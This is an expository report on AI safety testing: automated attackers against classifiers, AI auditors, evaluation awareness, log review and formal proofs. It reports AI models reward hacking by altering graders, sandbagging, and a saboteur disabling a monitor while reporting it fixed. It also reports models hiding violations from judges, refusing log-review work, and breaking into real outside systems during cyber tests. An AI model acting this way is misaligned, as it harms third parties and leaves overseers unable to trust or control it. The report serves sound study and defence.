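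The scoring was clearer in a test that compared Anvil with human experts at getting Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from users. Researchers scored each leak by how complete it was and counted only those above a threshold they had set in advance. Anvil produced its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the experts needed about 102,200. The timing of a first success depends a lot on luck, so Anvil's success rate after the same number of requests is more informative. After about 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. Anvil's worst leaks were about as severe as the experts' worst leaks.

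In a cybersecurity test, the result depended on the definition of success. Outside experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported succeeding in 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that in nine of those, a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run part of the attack. Anthropic's rule required the protected model to do all the work, so only two of the experts' successes counted. Under that rule, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations. A company worried about what criminals could achieve might prefer to count attacks that use a second model, since criminals can use one.

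Anvil had better findings than the humans but used a narrower range of strategies. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the biosecurity attacks into 54 strategies. Anvil had used 36 of these (67%) and the humans 48 (89%), with 30 used by both. Anvil's average score was higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only the humans used.

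The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both groups of testers missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If the two groups found strategies independently, the same calculation gives 36 × 48 / 30, or about 58 strategies in total, which would leave four undiscovered. But some strategies are easier to find than others, and researchers could give Anvil strategies to start from. Both increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

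Anvil also outperformed Anthropic's previous automated attacker, completing 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks compared with the older system's 75 on a similar budget. One difference was that Anvil could see the classifier's scores, so it could detect when a blocked request had come close to getting through. Outside attackers rarely have this information. The advantage is useful to a developer because a search that finds no violations is stronger evidence of safety when the attacker is better informed.

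### What happens when developers train on the findings

A developer that finds a violation will want to train the agent not to repeat it. Suppose the purchasing agent paid the $620 invoice because the email said the manager was on leave, and the company trains the agent on many such emails. The agent might learn not to pay without approval, whatever the excuse. It might learn only to distrust emails about managers on leave, and still pay when the supplier claims the approval system is down. Or it might learn to make payments the judge does not notice, for example by leaving them out of the log the judge reads.

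The original attack looks fixed in all three cases, so the company needs other tests to distinguish them:

| What the agent learned | Original attack | New attack | Bank statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow the rule | No breach in the log | No breach in the log | No breach |
| To resist one excuse | No breach in the log | Breach in the log | Breach |
| To hide breaches | No breach in the log | No breach in the log | Breach |

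In Anthropic's work on leaks of hidden reasoning, improvements to the classifiers cut the share of recorded attacks that got past them from 31.5% to 0.4%, almost 80-fold. But when Anvil could adapt its attacks to the new classifiers, it needed only about three times as many requests as before. Replaying the old attacks alone would have made the repair seem far more general than it was.

In real traffic, the rate of successful extraction fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, so these drops cannot be attributed entirely to Anvil. Still, results improved in real traffic as they did in the tests, which is some evidence that the repair was real.

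A company can also cause concealment by accident. Suppose the purchasing agent splits 100 orders a month to stay under the limit and mentions 90 of the splits in its written reasoning. The company trains the agent with a penalty for every mention, after which it splits 50 orders a month and mentions 20. A company that counted only the mentioned splits would see a 78% fall, but unmentioned splits have risen from 10 to 30. A monitor that relied on the agent's reasoning could have caught at most 90% of the splits before the training, and can now catch at most 40%.

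Training on an attacker's findings could have the same effect, because it discourages only what the judge detects. If the judge finds violations by reading the agent's reasoning, the easiest way for the agent to avoid the penalty may be to leave them out of its reasoning.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic's fellowship programme reported encouraging results on repairing models in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each fault, the agents could repeatedly test their methods on three to five benchmarks without seeing the questions.

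The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which discouraged narrow repairs because it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 0, where an ordinary average would give 33%. The researchers also used the operating system to block the agents' access to one benchmark. For all ten faults, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

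The team then chose among the leading methods by their results on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark was no longer a fully independent test of the winners. They therefore added a test that had played no part in the selection, using conversations staged by an AI auditor. The winning methods reduced almost every fault in these conversations too, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could optimise against only one benchmark, the results did not carry over to other tests.

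The repairs lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost ability, which could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor also caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by retraining an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. None of the 39 became a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The approach also requires a benchmark for the fault, so it offers little help with a rare violation that nobody has discovered.

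Skye and Eam used a simpler precaution in a small experiment. They let their agent test its repairs on 338 questions as often as it liked, but withheld another 337 until it had committed to a final version. A company can likewise keep some of the attacker's findings out of training, and leave one attacker out of training entirely.

### Why the attacker is itself a hazard

An attack model that finds weaknesses for its developer can also find them for anyone else who obtains it. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-Red because of its offensive abilities and the risk of misuse. The records of its successful attacks also need protection, because companies often keep older models running after a new one appears. GPT-5.6 resists most of these attacks, but GPT-Red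 could break nearly all the earlier models it faced.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that customers get models that resist attacks but don't have GPT-Red's skill at attacking. Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for its attacker and defender, with different instructions for each, so anyone who gets a copy of the defender may be able to ask it to attack.

Attacking models also have to run without some of the usual protections. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. With the safeguards off, the developer depends on the test environment to contain the model, and that containment can fail. In the four break-ins that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard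 in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

The purchasing company would face a smaller version of this risk if it ran an attacker against its live agent. A successful attack would make the agent pay a real invoice or send out real customer records. OpenAI's attacker practised on a simulated vending machine first, but its final test still affected real customers.

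## AI auditors: staged tests and the review of agent logs

A purchasing agent can break its rules even when nobody is attacking it. It might split an order because the office has run out of toner and the manager isn't answering, or report that it has checked an invoice when it hasn't. An attacker rewarded for only one kind of violation would probably never look for these. An *AI auditor* investigates more broadly, by staging situations or reading logs of the target's past work.

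### How a staged audit works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for staged audits, in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, building tests by hand takes so much engineering that researchers can cover only a handful of behaviours and will probably miss much of what matters.

A Petri audit starts with a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. For the purchasing agent, it might say that the office needs $800 worth of chairs by tomorrow, that the manager is on a flight, and that the auditor should find out whether the agent gets round the spending limit. The auditor, a language model, writes the instructions the agent would have received from the company. It then plays the colleague who needs the chairs. When the agent tries to pay, the auditor makes up the bank's reply. The conversation can run for many turns, and the auditor adapts to what the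 agent does. Afterwards a judge, usually another model, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user or taking drastic steps nobody requested.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 seeds. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once on each target, and three models from different developers judged the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Grok 4, from xAI, repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

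The scores can rank models, but they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use, because the mix of seeds is largely arbitrary, as Anthropic acknowledges. The seeds also limit what the audit can find. If no seed involves customer records, the auditor is unlikely to discover that the agent leaks them.

### Measuring recall with planted flaws

Researchers measure an auditor's recall with an *auditing game*. One team trains a known flaw into a model, and other people or AI auditors try to find it.

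Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores from its graders by illegitimate means and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start again from the same state as many times as the researchers like.

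Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that played the same game and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Parallel runs help only if something can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Ten independent investigations with a 13% success rate would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time, but would also produce eight or nine wrong ones on average. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so 42% may overstate how often it would find other flaws.

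Anthropic built two other auditors. The first wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The second held hundreds of conversations with a target model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

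### What AuditBench found

A test with one hidden objective covers only a small sample of possible flaws, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. Examples include flattering the user, inventing citations, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained in each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples of successful concealment, and the other, which worked better, also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with each pair of training methods gave 56 models.

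The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous measure of recall, because a company auditing its own agent would have to check all ten guesses.

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
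| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all put the target model in an unusual situation. Text completion, for example, removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which may bring out information that it withholds when it answers as an assistant. Each of these tools helped only when a second model generated a varied set of prompts. Without the second model, investigators never tried text completion in two thirds of their runs.

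The honesty tool altered the target's internal activity and often made the target admit to faults it did not have, so investigators followed false leads. Petri's summaries also distracted investigators, and those who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat alone. But the summaries also helped investigators find different flaws. With them, investigators found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found excessive concern for animals in 37, down from 60.

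Investigators easily found flaws that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but had more trouble with flaws that needed a particular trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary chat rarely exposed the flaw. When a tool made the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Investigators followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training. A purchasing agent that leaked records to only one supplier would be hard to detect for the same reason.

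In other cases, investigators had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Investigators used a tool to read the model's internal activity, and the output pointed to programming contests, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The target's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. Text completion with generated prompts had a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool's success rate was more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

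Suppose a company starts with a 30% estimate that its agent has a fault. A search with 87% recall that finds nothing would lower the estimate to about 5%, while one with 22% recall would lower it only to 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group best resembles future models with faults that nobody planted. They also caution that such narrowly trained faults may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely.

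### Evidence lost in the averages

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When the auditor asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model changed the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists and reported the problem fixed.

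Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the warnings were lost when it combined thousands of results. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04, too small a rise for anyone to notice. Averages are especially unsuitable for checking a rule that the agent must never break. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from the audit, so the test provides little evidence about whether the auditor would catch more careful ones.

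### When the target recognises the test

In one transcript, a saboteur refused an improper order to release a model. It wrote in its reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn trust for later sabotage. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. The main worry is that a target will behave better whenever it suspects a test.

Measured rates of evaluation awareness can be high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either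 way, given the awareness and the short testing period. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed up to then.

Reviewers who read a model's written reasoning can also miss awareness of a test that the model doesn't put into words. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic had earlier decided to withhold full results from tests involving blackmail and murder because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so clearly recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

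Discarding the runs in which the target mentions a test solves only part of the problem. Suppose the purchasing agent goes through 1,000 staged days, recognises the test on 600 of them, and mentions it on 400 of those. It overspends on 10% of the days it believes are real and never on the others. The company sees a violation rate of 4% (40 in 1,000). If it discards the 400 days with a mention, the rate rises to 6.7% (40 in 600), which is still below 10%.

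Evaluation awareness can also make a target behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Petri simulated everything outside the model. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled it out. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it knows that nobody can be hurt, the 60 runs are weak evidence of how it would behave on a real network.

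### Making staged tests more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of clues that can make the target suspect it is being tested. Some are part of the situation under test, such as an agent's unusual authority over payments, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Others are accidental, such as implausible emails from a supplier or contradictory replies from a bank. Anthropic rewrote the seeds to reduce accidental clues and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages before the target sees them. These changes reduced spoken evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

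In the more realistic scenarios, opportunities for misbehaviour came later in the conversation and were surrounded by routine material, so some targets overlooked them. If the customer table is in the ninth attachment of a long email thread and the purchasing agent never opens it, the run doesn't test whether the agent would leak the table. An auditor should therefore check that the target noticed the opportunity before counting the run as good behaviour.

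Staged tests also look more realistic when the auditor has materials from real deployments. In another project, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from such deployments. The *realism win rate*, which is how often a judge comparing a staged transcript with a real one picks the staged one as real, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The targets' rate of cheating on their tasks did not change significantly. Perhaps the artificiality of the earlier tests had little effect on cheating, or perhaps the targets could still recognise the improved tests as tests.

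Anthropic later introduced Dish, an add-on that runs Petri's tests inside the real software surrounding a deployed model, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI reached a realism win rate of 42.6% by replaying its employees' coding tasks with Astra. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays. The rate in the original work, which several different models had done, was 0.76%.

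### Reading the logs of real runs

An auditor that reads logs of an agent's real work doesn't need to stage tests, but it can only find violations that have already happened, and it still has to recognise them.

Hall and Thompson measured how well current models do this. They used a collection of METR's logs of models working on programming and research tasks, in which human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour. METR had tested AI auditors on these logs in 2025, and Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They looked for *reward hacking*, meaning cheating to get a better score, and for sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and altered the scoring function so that every answer would pass. Every auditor identified this as reward hacking.

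At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure mostly covers models that METR had told to underperform, with the instruction edited out of their reasoning. Models that underperform without being told to might leave different signs. Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

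### Why most alarms can be false

An auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate is less useful when violations are rare, because most of its reports will be false. Suppose a company has a million logs, of which 1,000 contain a violation. The auditor flags 800 of these, along with 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950. Only 800 of the 50,750 reports are real, about one in 63. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

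A second review can reduce the number of flagged logs. If another auditor with the same error rates examines only those logs, and its mistakes are independent of the first auditor's, it will flag 640 real violations and about 2,500 false alarms. About one report in five is then real, but the search misses 360 violations instead of 200. The improvement would be smaller if the two auditors tended to make the same mistakes.

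Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are unsuitable where nearly every violation must come to light, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged logs, *g*, for the auditor's known recall *r* and false-alarm rate *a*:

share of logs with a violation = (*g* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*).

With 50,750 flags in a million, this gives (0.05075 − 0.05)/0.75, or 0.1%, which is correct. But a small error in *a* can greatly distort the estimate when violations are rare. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on these logs is 5.1%, it will flag about 51,750 logs and the company will estimate 2,300 violations instead of 1,000. With 100,000 violations in the million logs, the same error would change the estimate by about 1%. The method therefore suits common faults, such as overstated progress reports, better than rare leaks of customer data.

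### The scans for Claude's break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for rare violations, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search, which covered 141,006 runs, had found three incidents by the day after it began. METR later investigated the OpenAI incident with the help of one of the models involved.

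All three occurred in exercises that asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a piece of data. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from it to enter the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

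This search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

A more capable auditor would not have helped, because the search never returned those transcripts. Recall is zero for any category of records that the search omits. A company that plants test cases to measure recall should therefore put them in the archive, where the search can miss them too. If the company handed them directly to the auditor, it would measure only how well the auditor reads them.

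Anthropic then searched the much wider collection of 481 million transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would do so about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it was well suited to finding break-ins but would have missed misconduct that never left the test environment.

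### Finding an incident and understanding it

In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had changed its assessment and regretted using the models' own statements to make strong claims about their beliefs.

The new evidence came mainly from replaying Mythos 5's run with changes. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the run's outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly reasoned that way for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to settle on publishing the package, this time with added evidence that the network was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but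 it acted outside its test environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live internet host stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead an auditor too. Anthropic ran new monitors on the incidents, and those that read the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. An auditor should check what the target did against outside records, such as bank statements or network logs, before accepting its explanation.

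Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When the company later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so it remains unclear how they would behave on a real network.

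### When the test causes the violation

The four incidents happened because Anthropic was testing its models. It had wrongly told Claude that there was no internet access, and had set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models, which were off for these tests, would have blocked the behaviour.

Telling a model that a test is simulated can therefore make a mistake in the setup more dangerous. If the company tells its purchasing agent that the bank is fake when the connection is live, the agent may make payments it would otherwise have refused. The test office should have no working connection to the bank, whatever the agent has been told.

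Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another precaution, a classifier that now monitors tests in progress for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

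## Proofs and certificates found by AI and checked by simple programs

When an attack or an audit finds nothing, the company has to estimate what the searcher missed. A proof that no run can break the rule makes this estimate unnecessary, because it covers even the runs nobody thought of. The company first has to express both the rule and the system in mathematics, and then someone has to find the proof.

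Suppose the company wants a guarantee that its payment program, the ordinary code that passes the agent's requests to the bank, enforces the spending limit no matter what the agent requests. The company asks a model, possibly the purchasing agent itself, to prove this from the code.

### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

A *formal proof* is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The number of possible lists grows with their length as quickly as the number of the agent's possible days does, but the checker only has to examine the one it receives. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than recognising one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people don't need to understand the proof or trust its author.

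A dishonest prover can't make a correct checker accept a false theorem. It can only withhold a proof that exists, which wastes the company's time without giving it false confidence. An unreliable prover is acceptable for the same reason. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter, describes Cobblestone, a tool that builds sound proofs out of language models' partly wrong attempts, at $1.25 and about 15 minutes per run. (Debate between AI models is an informal relative of this arrangement.)

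The company still has to trust four things:

- *The stated constraint.* The proof covers the rule as someone wrote it down, which may differ from the rule the company meant.
- *The model of the world.* If the proof assumes that only managers can create approvals, it fails once the agent obtains a manager's password.
- *The link to the running system.* The bank must be connected to the program that the proof describes, and not to last month's version.
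- *The checker.* An error in it could let a false proof through.

### A barrier certificate worked by hand

A *certificate* is a mathematical object, such as a proof, that a simple program can check to confirm that a constraint holds. For systems that change over time, engineers often use a *barrier certificate*, a function that separates the unsafe states from those the system can reach.

Suppose a machine is *x* millimetres away from its correct position, and each second the error halves:

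*x*′ = 0.5*x*,

where *x*′ is the value one second later. The machine starts with an error of at most 1 mm in either direction, and an error of 2 mm or more is unsafe. The function *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 is a barrier certificate because it meets three conditions:

1. *B* is zero or negative at every possible start. There *x*² is at most 1, so *B* is at most 0.
2. *B* is positive at every unsafe state. There *x*² is at least 4, so *B* is at least 3.
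3. *B* never turns positive from a value of zero or below. If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *x*² ≤ 1, so *B*(*x*′) = 0.25*x*² − 1 is at most −0.75.

The machine starts with *B* at or below zero, and no step can make *B* positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. This argument covers infinitely many starting positions and runs of any length, which no number of simulations could do.

The certificate holds only for a machine whose error really halves. If wear makes the error grow by 10% each second instead, a machine that starts at 1 mm passes 2 mm after eight seconds. A search inside a wrong dynamics model has the same weakness.

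### How a learner and a verifier find certificates

Few real systems have a certificate that a person can guess, but a program can search for one in a loop. A *learner* proposes a function, and a *verifier* looks for a state where the function breaks one of the conditions. The learner then uses that state, called a *counterexample*, to repair the function.

For the machine, the learner might try functions of the form *x*² − *c*:

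| Proposal | Counterexample | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² − 0.5 | *x* = 1 | A possible start, but *B* is 0.5 |
| *x*² − 5 | *x* = 2 | An unsafe state, but *B* is −1 |
| *x*² − 2 | None exists | Nothing, so this is a certificate |

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses a neural network as *B*. The learner trains the network quickly but can't guarantee that it is correct between the training points. The verifier is an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. The loop ends when the solver proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out. A timeout is not evidence that the system is unsafe, because there may be a certificate that the learner hasn't found.

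Some solvers also reject valid certificates. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses a solver called dReal for formulas that include functions such as sines and exponentials. dReal finds a counterexample whenever one exists, but it allows a small numerical tolerance and may report counterexamples that aren't real. It could reject *x*² − 1 in the machine example, because at *x* = 1 the function is exactly zero and meets the first condition with no margin. The function *x*² − 2 has a wider margin. Such errors make the learner run extra rounds, but they never cause the solver to accept a false certificate.

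### Neural controllers and the limits of size

The same method can cover a system that a neural network steers. Suppose the machine's error would grow by half each second without correction, and a network adds a correction *u*, so that *x*′ = 1.5*x* + *u*. A network with two units can compute

*u* = max(0, −*x*) − max(0, *x*),

which always equals −*x*. The machine with its controller then follows *x*′ = 0.5*x* again, and the certificate above proves it safe. Without the network, a machine that starts at 1 mm would pass 2 mm after two seconds.

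To prove this from the network itself, the verifier has to account for whether each unit is on or off. With 100 units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can exclude many combinations at once, but the computation required tends to grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of quantities that describe the system.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) extends the loop to systems with unknown equations by deriving a model from one sufficiently varied recording. Its conditions cover several steps at a time, and in experiments this produced certificates where the usual conditions failed. According to the paper, the loop's limits on size remain. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann doubts that anyone can write a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, but thinks learned certificates are a promising alternative,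 because training one may be feasible where writing one by hand is hopeless.

### How far AI provers have come

Proofs in mathematics and about ordinary software have grown much larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in the Lean language in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and the mathematicians already translating it into Lean expected to need years.

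According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The AI agents made many mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, another agent's objection led one of them to realise that it had approved a false lemma. A false lemma can waste the agents' time, but it can't make the theorem wrong, because Lean won't accept a proof of it.

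The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, assuming that any other theorems that theorem relied on were true. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt the proof as a single project, which fails to build if any step is missing or if the proof uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. An outside tool compared the final statement with a reference version, and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the entire proof. A full build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores.

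In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, provided that the processor and operating system behave as modeled.

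*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines per machine instruction for a typical program. The specifications came from existing *fuzzing* tests, which run a program on random inputs. While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that those tests had missed. A failed proof attempt can therefore reveal violations if the prover investigates the step it can't complete.

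### Why this does not show that a language model obeys a rule

Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and "exits without a crash" has a precise meaning for any program. The rule against sending customer records outside the company has no such short or precise statement, because a formal version would have to distinguish a leak from a legitimate delivery note in every possible wording.

The structure of a language model is the other obstacle. The code that runs the model is fairly short, and Claude might well be able to prove that it never crashes. But the model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, which that code treats as data, so the same proof would hold whether or not the model leaks the customer table. A proof about behavior would have to cover what the model computes from those numbers for every email the agent might read, and solvers already have difficulty with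 far smaller networks.

The payment program is a better target because it is ordinary code. A proof that it enforces the limit holds for every request, so the proof needs no assumptions about the agent's motives or training. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even though nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian. A proof about the payment program shows that the agent cannot exceed the limit, but it does not show whether the agent would try to, and it does not cover the emails.

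### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for much more than payment programs. In their proposal, a *guaranteed safe* AI system has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm.

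"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for verifiers, specifications and world models by how much safety they would provide. On the verifier scale, which runs from 0 to 10, automated red-teaming is at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer at least knows how much of the space of possibilities remains unsearched. The specification scale goes up to 7. A rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2, and an AI auditor's judge is roughly at this level too. A hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as the spending limit, is at level 3. The world model scale goes up to 5, and a learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1.

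The guarantee can account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With *ε* at 0.1%, this lower bound is 97% for a 30-step day but only 37% for 1,000 steps. Long tasks therefore need an extremely accurate model, or a proof that still holds when parts of the model are wrong.

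### Can anyone specify the world, or harm?

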